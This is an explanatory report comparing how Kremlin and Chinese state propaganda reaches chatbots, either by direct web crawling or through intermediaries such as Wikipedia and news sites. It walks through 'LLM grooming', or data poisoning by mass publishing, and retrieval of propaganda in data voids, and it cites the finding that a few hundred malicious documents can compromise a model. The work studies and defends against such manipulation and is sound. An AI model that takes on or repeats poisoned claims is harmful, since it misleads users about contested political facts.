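# Propaganda in AI models: trusted intermediaries compared with direct crawling

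## How propaganda can reach a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word by processing an enormous collection of text. Developers take most of this text from the open web, where governments and their helpers also publish material meant to sway opinion, some of it false. Researchers and journalists have found traces of that material in chatbots' answers, but they disagree about how it gets there and which route does the most harm.

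In direct crawling, software that gathers web text collects pages from propaganda sites. Propaganda can also arrive through a trusted intermediary, a site that developers, search engines or readers treat as reliable and that passes on material from a propaganda source. Wikipedia, fact-checking services and news aggregators can all be intermediaries. Some argue that intermediaries do more damage because developers and search engines give them extra weight. Others argue that the volume of directly crawled pages matters more, or that both routes matter mainly in data voids, topics with so little reliable material that unreliable pages dominate.

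Either kind of site can affect a chatbot during training or retrieval. Training alters the model itself, months before anyone asks a question. Retrieval happens after the question, when the chatbot searches for pages and reads them before it answers.

### The Pravda network

Much of the evidence concerns one Russian operation, the Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth"). The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, which its software copies and translates. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab),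 counted more than 150 websites and more than eighty languages. In March 2026 the network's five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.

Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), citing the ratings company NewsGuard, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. This is consistent with the figure of up to 10,000 a day that The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (2025) took from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group. Almost nobody visits the network's sites. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators were most likely targeting language models, and called the practice LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text so that models will learn or retrieve it.

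In February 2026, for example, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels turned one short news item into dozens of posts and pages in eleven languages. According to the item, Ukraine's president had described the front as "catastrophic" in a call with Belgium's prime minister. It came from the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that does not usually cover politics, and DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call.

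### From a propaganda site into a model's weights

Russian outlets have long spread the false claim that the United States was making biological weapons in Ukraine. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article on the supposed "biolabs". The article's path into a model began at Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build most open training datasets. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl saved RT's article at least 17 times in 2023.

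Web design partly determines what a crawler collects. The English-language Pravda site offers a sitemap, a directory that leads crawlers to its pages. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media, built its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it saved the pages without their text.

A long series of deletions follows. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, published their counts:

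| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklists, spam rules and an English-only test | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Before the last step, a quality filter, a program that scores web pages, sorted the remaining pages into twenty tiers within each of 24 topics. The developers used the tiers to choose which pages to drop and which to repeat. About one in eighty of the documents in the table's first row remained in its last row. A pipeline like this reduces 17 identical captures of an RT article to one. Its copy detector can't match translations of the Radio Prima story because they share too few words, but its language test deletes every version except the English one.

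The training mix determines what share of the model's training text comes from each source. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the model's weights slightly with each batch of text from the mix. The weights are the billions of internal numbers that store what the model has learned. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller set of text chosen for quality. Olmo 3's pretraining covered 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its midtraining covered 100 billion.

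To test whether RT's article had reached Meta's training data, DFRLab gave the article's opening to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the later training that makes a chatbot. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, though weaker evidence of how it got there. DFRLab credits the 17 captures, but Meta removes duplicates, and the same words could have come from any site that had copied the article.

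The test found nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A site's presence in the archive does not guarantee that its text ends up in the model. But the result does not prove that Meta's filters caught the site, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

### From the same site into an answer

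Retrieval skips nearly all of this. A search engine's crawler fetches the RT page and adds it to an index. When someone asks a chatbot about laboratories in Ukraine, the chatbot queries the search engine and gives the model the text of a handful of results along with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights. The page can affect answers soon after publication, and it stops affecting them once the search engine drops it.

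In early 2025, NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about false claims that Russia was promoting. A third of the responses repeated the falsehoods, according to The Washington Post, which used the bioweapons story as its example. Such a test measures how often chatbots repeat false claims but not how the claims reached them, because an answer without a cited source can come from the model's weights or from a search.

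Citations make it easier to trace how propaganda reached a model's answer. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on research by the think tank Demos, describes a Mistral model that confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. The model cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. Narrow questions carry the most risk. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains that when mainstream outlets have written nothing about a topic, chatbots retrieve from whichever sites do cover it, and that propagandists often create such sites for this purpose.

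### Through Wikipedia, a fact-check note and a news site

Suppose a Wikipedia editor writes a sentence about the laboratories and cites a Pravda page. The claim is now in an encyclopedia that developers include in nearly every open training collection and that chatbots can also retrieve. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found nearly 2,000 links to the network in Wikipedia articles. Many supported more routine material than this. On Russian-language Wikipedia, they were mostly used for biographies, chronologies and regional politics. The Ukrainian pages that cited Pravda sites included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which the Kremlin would be unlikely to promote.

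On the social network X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. DFRLab examined 153 notes that referred to Pravda sites and found that most did so to refute them. About 25 dealt with a story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood celebrities. Such a note repeats the claim and points to its source, but a model that trains on the whole note also trains on the denial.

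Propaganda can reach a model through news sites that repeat a story without a denial. A staged video purported to show Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. When The Washington Post asked Microsoft's Copilot about it in April 2025, Copilot said that there had been such reports and that some viewers doubted the video. It referred the user to an article on the site American Military News, which cited Ian Miles Cheong, an influencer who writes for RT. A reader would have had to check the article's source, and then who he writes for, to find the Russian connection.

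Propagandists also try to build their own intermediaries. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, with plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks. Such a site becomes a trusted intermediary only when developers, search engines or readers start to rely on it.

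### Links, claims and wording

An intermediary can pass on a link to the propaganda page, a paraphrase of the claim, or the original wording. Llama has memorised wording that spread through press-release distribution. DFRLab got the model to reproduce, almost verbatim, a 2023 release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted its documentary on the Iraq War.

Most links disappear in training. Developers convert each page's code into plain text before they filter it. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) calls this step key to building a web-scale dataset. The makers of the FineWeb and RefinedWeb datasets do this with a tool called Trafilatura, which leaves out link targets by default, according to its *Core functions*. Others have used the ready-made plain text from Common Crawl, which also supplies raw pages and metadata (*FLUX*, 2026).

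Most makers of training sets also convert Wikipedia articles to plain text and lose the references, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025), a cleaned version of Wikipedia in 325 languages, leaves out most sections headed "References" or "External links".

Link addresses can sometimes remain in extracted text. The Olmo 3 team extracted its web text with Resiliparse, whose documentation is inconsistent about whether link targets are kept by default. Its guide, *HTML2Text*, shows default output without them, but its reference page lists the same setting as on. The *Dataset Card* for Marin, an open model project, describes Wikipedia text without reference sections, but the project's conversion method keeps links within sentences. Extractors also treat web addresses typed out in full as ordinary text.

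A count of Pravda links on Wikipedia is therefore a poor guide to what models learn in training. Models usually learn from the sentence beside the link, without the link itself. Without its footnote, a sentence that rests on a Pravda page looks just like one that rests on a court record. Ordinary web pages lose their labels too. *CORTEX* (2026) compares four widely used pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and reports that they extract no page metadata, such as the publication date. In retrieval, a link can still matter because a chatbot can open it or show it to the user.

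### Counting a route's influence

For training, a rough account of a route's influence on one claim is a product of four numbers:

*influence = pages × share that survives filtering × passes × effect of each exposure*

A pass is one complete reading of a source during training. The effect of an exposure is how much one reading changes the model's tendency to repeat a claim. In an invented example, a propaganda network publishes 10,000 pages containing a claim, 1% survive filtering, and the model reads each of those once, for 100 exposures. Twenty Wikipedia articles repeat the claim, all survive filtering, and the model makes three passes over them, for 60 exposures. Wikipedia then has the greater influence only if one exposure there has more than about 1.7 times the effect of one on the crawled pages.

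The competing views differ over which factor matters most. Those who worry about intermediaries expect text from them to have higher survival, more passes and perhaps a stronger effect per exposure. Those who stress volume point to the number of pages. Those who stress data voids hold that the effect of an exposure depends on how much other text on the topic contradicts it. The effect can also be negative, when a page refutes the claim, and it can shrink with repetition. *Olmo 3* reports avoiding more than about four to seven repetitions of any category of text, because further copies add little.

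Retrieval needs a shorter sum:

*influence on an answer = chance that the chatbot finds the page × chance that it believes the page*

A chatbot "believes" a claim here if its answer presents the claim as true. A page that a chatbot finds and then refutes does little harm. Copilot gave some credence to the Trump effigy story, while ChatGPT told The Washington Post that the video was debunked Russian disinformation. An intermediary might make a chatbot more likely to find a claim, by ranking higher in search, or more likely to believe it, by making the claim look sounder.

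### What "more damage" can mean

One route can do more damage per page than another but less in total. In the invented example, each Wikipedia article yields three exposures and each propaganda page yields 0.01, but the propaganda pages supply more exposures overall because there are more than 300 times as many of them.

The routes also differ in how much damage they do per unit of the operator's effort. Software produces another Pravda page with almost no work. A Wikipedia edit takes more work and has to get past other editors; The Washington Post reported that the operation probably used human contractors to place its links. When a news site picks up a story on its own, the operator does no extra work.

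Propaganda is also hard to remove once a model has trained on it. A chatbot's developer can block a propaganda domain from search results, but DFRLab holds that only a full and very expensive retraining removes harmful text from a model's weights. Wikipedia's editors can delete a false sentence in minutes, but older copies of the encyclopedia stay in use. The *Olmo 3* developers used web pages dating up to the end of 2024 but a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so their training data still included any errors in that copy that editors fixed later.

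## The case that trusted intermediaries do more damage

The argument starts with the extra weight that developers and search engines give some sites, Wikipedia above all. A claim made there reaches models more often than the same claim on an obscure news portal. The claim's origin also gets lost when an encyclopedia or newspaper column repeats a line from the Russian state news agency TASS without mentioning the agency. Readers who would have distrusted TASS are then less wary, and a chatbot that treats Russian state media with caution gets no signal to do so.

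Most people who make this case study Russian influence operations. DFRLab and CheckFirst set it out in March 2025 in their audit of Pravda links on Wikipedia and X. A month later, in *Exposing Pravda*, Châtelet (2025), who co-wrote the audit, accused the Pravda network of "poisoning AI tools and Wikipedia" by posing as an authoritative source. The Washington Post took up the argument that April. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, extended it to news sites and blogs in *Link by link* (2025).

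Most of these sources stop short of claiming that trusted intermediaries do more damage than direct crawling. The Post describes a flood of articles aimed at crawlers and adds that links on Wikipedia make the tactic "even more effective". ISD writes that citations on platforms such as Wikipedia likely heighten the network's impact. Both treat intermediaries as multiplying the effect of mass publishing. Châtelet comes closer to ranking the routes, since he traces Western users' exposure to pro-Kremlin messages to models trained on material such as Wikipedia. But none of them measured how much each route contributes, so the case for "more damage" depends on how strong each step of the argument is.

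### Extra weight

The Washington Post says many AI companies give special weight to Facebook and especially to Wikipedia as accurate sources, but it cites no company or document in support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity did not respond to its interview requests, and Microsoft declined.

According to DFRLab, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens in the dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mix. Wikipedia was therefore weighted at five times its share of the dataset, though GPT-3 was released in 2020 and is several generations old. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network*, the company's own summary of the audit, calls Wikipedia a primary source for Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and ChatGPT, but a 3% share is too small to support that description.

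*Small edits, large models* (2026) examines whether advocacy organisations could change what chatbots say about their causes by editing Wikipedia. It uses revision histories to isolate the changes that one group of editors made, then estimates the influence of those changes with gradient-based attribution. This technique compares the change in a model's weights that a training text would cause with the change that would make a given answer more likely. The more closely the directions of the two changes align, the more credit the text receives. The paper concludes that editing Wikipedia is one way to influence a model. This supports the first step of the argument better than a count of links can, because it starts from the words that editors changed. However, it is still an estimate, and a weaker test than training one model with the edits and another without them.

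### Lost origins

The Washington Post describes a process of information laundering, in which stories from outlets banned by the European Union, such as TASS, move through sites that look independent, including the Pravda network, to Wikipedia pages and public Facebook groups. DFRLab argues that this lets material from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik get around sanctions, because the Wikipedia footnote names a Pravda site instead of the original outlet.

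Some of this laundering happens before any trusted site is involved. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the Post that operators have an incentive to create outlets that obscure where a narrative comes from, and that the Pravda network appears to be doing this. A crawler that collects a Pravda page directly therefore also gets a disguised version of the TASS story. A trusted intermediary provides a better disguise, because a developer can put known Pravda domains on a blocklist but will not block Wikipedia or *The Atlantic*.

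### Lowered guard

Evidence for the third step is thinner. ISD points out that Pravda links appeared even on sites with strong editorial practices, and infers that the articles looked credible enough to pass formal checks. This is some evidence of how wary journalists are when they come across a Pravda page. It is plausible that their readers then trust the claim more, but ISD did not test this.

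In what it calls a simple test, DFRLab prompted ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini to see whether the chatbots would identify or warn about material from Pravda sites. None did, although some of the sources they listed were reports that exposed the network. Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected an initiative on military aid to Ukraine for 2025.

This result counts against the argument. If chatbots in early 2025 would pass on material from a Pravda site without a warning, the operators had little need to make it look respectable through Wikipedia. An intermediary's reputation matters more once chatbots discount the original source. A direct test would give a chatbot the same false claim on a Pravda page and on a reputable one, and compare how often it accepted the claim from each. DFRLab's test did not include this comparison.

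### What the Wikipedia audit counted

CheckFirst used Wikipedia's programming interface to find every article with a link to a known Pravda site. The audit turned up 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, leading to 162 of the network's sites. The editions for which it gave figures were these:

| Wikipedia edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
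| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

Nearly four-fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions. English, the language that matters most in many training sets, had 7%. English Wikipedia had close to 7 million articles at the time, so at most about one in 50,000 contained a Pravda link. The links cluster in articles on the war and the people in it, so that average can understate the problem for someone who asks a chatbot about the war. Even so, the audit describes a local problem more than general contamination of the encyclopedia.

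The most frequently linked domain was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab had identified as the first version of the network. The pace of new links rose after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Demand for sources on the war can explain the start of that rise more easily than a plan to influence chatbots can.

Many of the links support biographies, chronologies and military details. DFRLab argues that even these citations give the network a long-term presence in the historical record and shape accounts of events as they happen. This argument has some merit for human readers, who may come to trust a site because they keep seeing it in footnotes. It is weaker for model training, because a model learns nothing false from a correct date of birth, whoever published it.

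The number of links also doesn't show how often the articles repeat claims from the linked pages. CheckFirst analysed the articles with a language model and published results on their subjects, but not the number of sentences that repeat a false or slanted claim from the cited page. That number could be a few dozen or most of the 1,907. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that training keeps the sentences even where it drops the links, which makes the number of such sentences more important than the number of links.

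### Who added the links

The audit does not identify the editors. DFRLab infers a strategy from bursts of activity, such as those on Russian Wikipedia in October 2022 and September 2024, and from biographies that overlap between languages, which it takes as a sign of coordination. Both patterns have ordinary explanations, because volunteer editors write more when there is more news and often translate an article together with its references.

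Claims about who placed the Pravda links became more definite as others repeated them. DFRLab had written that "Wikipedia contributors" were citing Pravda sites. An article in The Washington Post then attributed the links to the Russian operation and its probable contractors. In August 2025 two Republican chairs on the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. They cited Châtelet's article as an investigation of "hostile nation-state actors" who manipulated Wikipedia and news outlets used to train chatbots. They asked for any records of coordinated editing by states, and for identifying details, including IP addresses, of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had acted against. The letter contains no new evidence about who placed the links.

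Some propaganda edits to Wikipedia are deliberate. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022) examined accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and that Wikipedia later blocked. It mapped the other pages these accounts had edited, and the pattern suggested that some people had split their edits on related pages among several accounts to avoid detection. Among the edits that added references to state-affiliated media, the study found a number that fitted Kremlin narratives.

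Careless citation is also an old problem. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a pilot study of references to four outlets with links to Russian intelligence: SouthFront, NewsFront, InfoRos and the Strategic Culture Foundation. One of its three research questions was whether editors had added the references on purpose or through negligence. The answer doesn't affect a model's training, because the text is the same either way. But it matters a great deal for the operator's costs and for prevention, since Wikipedia can block a hostile account but needs to warn an honest, hurried editor about the source.

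### Notes that debunk

The figures for X are weaker evidence for the argument than those for Wikipedia, because most of the Community Notes in the audit disputed the content. Of the 153 notes, about 110 provided counterevidence, about 70 called the content fake or fabricated, and about 45 explicitly mentioned Russian propaganda (a note could fall into several groups). About ten included domain registration records to show the Russian connection. Training experiments would be needed to show whether a model can absorb a claim from a text that refutes it.

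CheckFirst replies that X's users produced the 153 notes over three years, while CheckFirst's monitoring tool captured 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com in under three months of 2025. This is good evidence that corrections reach only a small part of the propaganda on X. It isn't evidence that the notes themselves spread propaganda, and if anything it suggests that X needs more of them.

ISD argues that an intermediary can do harm even when it rejects the claim it links to. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a sign of trust and relevance, even when the surrounding text is hostile. A fact-checker who links to a Pravda article to refute it may therefore push that article up the search results, where a chatbot or a person can find it without the refutation.

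The mechanism is real, but the size of its effect is unknown. Wikipedia uses a "nofollow" tag to ask search engines not to count its outgoing links as endorsements, so ISD's point applies less to Wikipedia than to news sites and blogs. ISD did not measure how Pravda pages ranked before and after they gained links, and it leaves the question of how search engines surface the network to future research. It also cites another of its studies, which found that popular chatbots rarely cite Pravda links, so any boost in search rankings had not yet led chatbots to cite the pages often. Fact-checkers can avoid the risk by linking to an archived copy or printing the address as plain text.

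### Links from news sites and blogs

ISD's study is the best evidence that other sites cite the network uncritically. ISD identified 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. It kept the 303 that published in English, chose one linking page from each, and classified by hand how the page treated its source.

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
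|---|---|
| As credible, with no word about its origin or bias | 81% |
| As Russian, but without mention of an influence operation | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Link only in a marginal place, such as the comments | 5% |

Thirty-four sites with more than a million visits a month had pages that treated the network as credible, including articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Another 15 sites of that size, including The Washington Post, mentioned only the network's Russian origin. NewsGuard was the only site with that much traffic to explain what the network was.

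About 40% of the pages had Russia or Ukraine in the headline, and many of those echoed the pro-Russian narrative in the article they linked to. Another 15% dealt with American policy, although only 2% of the network's output mentions the United States. ISD concludes that the network publishes so much that writers can easily find its articles. If so, mass publishing and trusted intermediaries are hard to separate, because mass publishing supplies the articles that intermediaries link to.

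Most of the 303 sites were not the kind of trusted intermediary the argument depends on. More than three-quarters published mainly commentary, ranging from *Jacobin* and the *National Interest* to personal blogs. About 5% were Russian state-linked sites such as RT, which are not neutral intermediaries. News outlets, fact-checkers, universities and non-profits made up nearly 20%, or roughly 60 sites. A link from a little-read blog adds one more page to the crawl, and developers have no particular reason to give that page extra weight.

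The 81% is a share of sites that had already linked to the network, so it doesn't measure how common such links are in the press as a whole. It also doesn't distinguish a writer who repeated a false story from one who needed a source for an official's remark.

ISD also found that about 245 pages treating the network as credible drew more than 22,000 engagements on Facebook, X, Reddit and Pinterest, while about nine pages explaining what the network was drew roughly 9,500. ISD calls the second group less popular, but its pages averaged around a thousand engagements, compared with around 90 for the first group. Because the second group is so small, one or two widely shared articles could account for the difference. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that readers prefer the uncritical version.

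### Claims without links

A reputable site can also repeat a Kremlin narrative without linking to anything. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in search results. They wrote queries about twenty narratives that recur in Russian state media, such as the claim that Western sanctions mainly hurt Europe. They ran the queries in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Trained coders then judged 2,183 of the resulting pages by their content, regardless of the publisher's reputation.

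They found that 388 pages, or 18%, supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of known propaganda sites caught 137 of these and missed 251. About 173 of the missed pages (69%) were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites, which is more than the blocklist caught. One of these pages was a commentary in the German daily *taz*, which argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and had come back on Europe like a boomerang.

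This is the strongest support for the view that ordinary sites, taken together, matter more than notorious ones. A major limitation is that Tonneau and colleagues measured agreement with a narrative and did not trace where a page's author got it. The *taz* commentator may have reached that conclusion from trade figures rather than Russian propaganda. Many people in the West independently believe some of the twenty narratives, such as the claim that the United States strives for global dominance. A page like this can push a chatbot's answer toward the Kremlin's position, but it is an intermediary only if the claim came from a propaganda source. Agreement between the coders was also only moderate, and it was lowest in English.

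In the same data, Wikipedia, the intermediary that gets the most attention in this debate, was among the sources least likely to support a Kremlin narrative. Only 3% of its pages did, compared with about 20% of pages from news and government sites and 25% of those from blogs. Wikipedia made up about 5% of the sample, so the 3% represents around three pages. The searches date from January 2024, before much of the Pravda network's expansion, so the rate may have changed since.

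### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked papers from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm introduced in the previous section, show the agency's own perspective. Baker and Bengani reviewed 73 files, dated between May 2023 and April 2026, for a Bloomberg report published in June 2026. European officials and researchers told them the files looked genuine. The reporters also used old domain name records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at a single Russian internet address.

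One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, was for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia before its 7 June election. Editors would track the most-read pages and add their own links and blocks of information to them. The plan included false claims that a leading politician had committed crimes, and it forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months. The reporters found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, and the company hosting them has since suspended them. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*, a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, the sites held altered copies of Russian-language Wikipedia articles.

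A paper on a similar project for Germany said that 200,000 pages already existed. It set a target of 100 edited articles a month and proposed to "train" six AI platforms a month on them. An outside firm can't train ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so "train" probably means placing the articles where chatbots will find them, or giving them to chatbots in conversation. If the pages are mostly copied encyclopedia entries, as in the Armenian case, a year of edits would change 1,200 of them and leave more than 99% untouched, and the accurate pages would help hide the altered ones.

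The agency applied the same idea to think tanks. UNITED24 Media describes the website of a "World Center for Strategic Studies", which rewrites reports from reputable institutions and changes their conclusions. One article summarised a study by the French Institute of International Relations and added claims that Europe was in a severe political and economic crisis.

These plans show that the operators value a trustworthy appearance, which fits the argument for intermediaries, but they don't show that the operators have given up on volume. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told Baker and Bengani that the agency's approach was to flood search engines with material that refers to itself, as an indirect way into chatbots. A Wikipedia clone also lacks the advantage that the argument attributes to the real one. Developers who want to give Wikipedia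 extra weight can download it from Wikimedia, but a clone would have to come in through the general crawl, like any other propaganda site, and software that removes near-copies might delete many of its pages.

The files are poor evidence that any of this works. Page counts and monthly targets measure the agency's activity, and a contractor for Russian officials has every reason to make its work look effective. Media.am, an Armenian site, reports that the agency's Wikipedia clone has more than 50,000 edited pages, according to the agency's 2026 papers. At the German target of 100 a month, that would take over forty years, so the number probably includes automatic changes or is inflated. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, whom Russian operators had targeted with false stories, won the June election decisively, though an election result is a crude measure of what chatbots were telling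 voters.

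## The case that direct crawling does more damage

Propagandists who put a false claim on Wikipedia have to get it past editors, who may delete it or add a denial. On their own sites they can publish the claim as often as they like, in whatever words they choose. There are millions of these pages, and the argument from volume is that crawlers collect enough of them for models to learn the claim without help from any trusted site, even though a single page may have little chance of surviving the filters and little effect if it does.

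### LLM grooming

The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Its researchers reasoned that the larger a body of pro-Russian text is, the more likely a model is to absorb it. They thought the Pravda network was probably meant for software, mainly because it served people so badly. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and machine translation turned BRICS, the bloc of emerging economies, into "BRIKS". The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the 67 Telegram channels the researchers counted had eight subscribers or fewer.

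All this shows that few people read the network, but it doesn't show that its operators were thinking of language models. The project's evidence on timing is weak. Its report dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report says early 2022. The researchers also suggested two other motives, which could coexist with the first. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and encyclopedias come across their material. They might also be exploiting the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have met repeatedly, especially from several sources. Under either motive, mass publishing is a way to reach intermediaries as well as an alternative to them.

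The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is uncertain. The researchers counted what ten of the network's 97 sites published over two days each in January and February 2025, found an average of 213 articles per site, and scaled this up. The Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample. The US site, which was not in the sample, published more in two days than all ten together, so the true rate was probably higher. The estimate was a rate for early 2025, but Gizmodo and Meduza both gave it as the number of articles published in 2024. Pulse Z, a European news site, reports lower figures for 2024 from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, of about 6,000 articles a day, or 2.2 million in all. By May 2025 the network was publishing up to 23,000 a day.

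Much of this is repetition. The network can put one article on dozens of sites, and many of those sites now have an English option that shows the same English text. Deduplication is meant to remove such copies. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged in a footnote that it did not know whether developers would remove them, but makers of open datasets generally do, at least in part. The number of different articles therefore matters more than the number of pages, and the project did not estimate how many different articles there were.

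Some developers take the threat seriously anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, gives LLM grooming as one reason for excluding the network's sites from the model's training data.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Pages can affect training only if a crawler collects them. In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language Pravda site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

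DFRLab concedes that 40,000 Pravda pages is "paltry" next to the billions of pages in the archive. It is also small next to the network's own output. The site's list of pages grew much faster than the archive's copy of it, so the number of pages archived depended more on the crawler's limits than on how much the operators published. About one in twelve of the pages that passed Olmo 3's spam and English tests reached the final training mix. At that rate, about 3,300 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would reach it.

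Even so, DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is possible, because the site concentrates on a few subjects. Testing it would require knowing how many other English pages cover those subjects, which DFRLab does not report.

It is also unclear why the crawler began to collect so much more from the site. DFRLab thinks the domain probably became more valuable to Common Crawl's software, but doesn't explain why. If the reason was links from other sites, then intermediaries helped get the network crawled.

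### What Llama could and could not show

DFRLab ran its memory test on Llama 3.1 405B Base because few large models without chatbot training are public. Llama's training data ends in December 2023. Eleven months later, Common Crawl still had only 37 articles from the English Pravda site, so Llama's training data can have included almost nothing from that site. If Llama failed to reproduce Pravda articles, that would not show whether a newer model trained on the 40,000 pages could, so DFRLab tested Llama on older propaganda.

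The results suggest that the number of pages on a site doesn't decide whether a model reproduces its text. Llama reproduced an RT article that Common Crawl had saved only 17 times, but nothing from Doppelgänger's nearly 10,000 archived pages. Repetition of the same passage probably matters more, since models memorise a text more readily the more often they see it. One article copied to a hundred places should therefore leave more memorised text in a model than a hundred articles that each appear once, provided deduplication doesn't remove the copies.

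Llama's memorisation of a press release from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, supports the opposing view that trusted intermediaries do more damage. CGTN sent the release through PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements to news sites. Llama had also memorised phone numbers and web addresses from commercial announcements by companies linked to Glassbridge, the group of Chinese PR firms. Press-release services apparently get text into training data whether or not it is political. By contrast, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from the pages that Glassbridge had built to carry state media.

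Memorising an article also doesn't mean a model will present its claims as true. If a model can continue an RT story from its first sentence, its answers may still contradict the story when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab relied on other research for evidence of harm, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model.

### State-scripted text in Chinese training data

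The best evidence for the effect of volume comes from China, where the state can place its text in hundreds of newspapers that people actually read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces that text from training data to chatbots' answers in six linked studies.

The first study compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl, with two collections of state text. One contained about 423,000 newspaper articles that appeared to follow scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

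The researchers broke every document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State text is therefore most common in the documents from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

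The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because it includes state text from any site but Wikipedia's text only from Wikipedia. When the researchers also counted Wikipedia's text on other sites, the ratio fell to 12.

Even 12 is too high for many real training mixes, because developers often add a full copy of Wikipedia to the crawled pages. The researchers' copy of Chinese Wikipedia had about 1.4 million documents, so the 3.1 million matches outnumber it by little more than two to one. A developer who ran three passes over Wikipedia and one over the crawl would train the model on Wikipedia articles more often than on documents with state text. State text is abundant, but developers can cancel much of its advantage in volume by giving Wikipedia more weight.

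### Where the matching text came from

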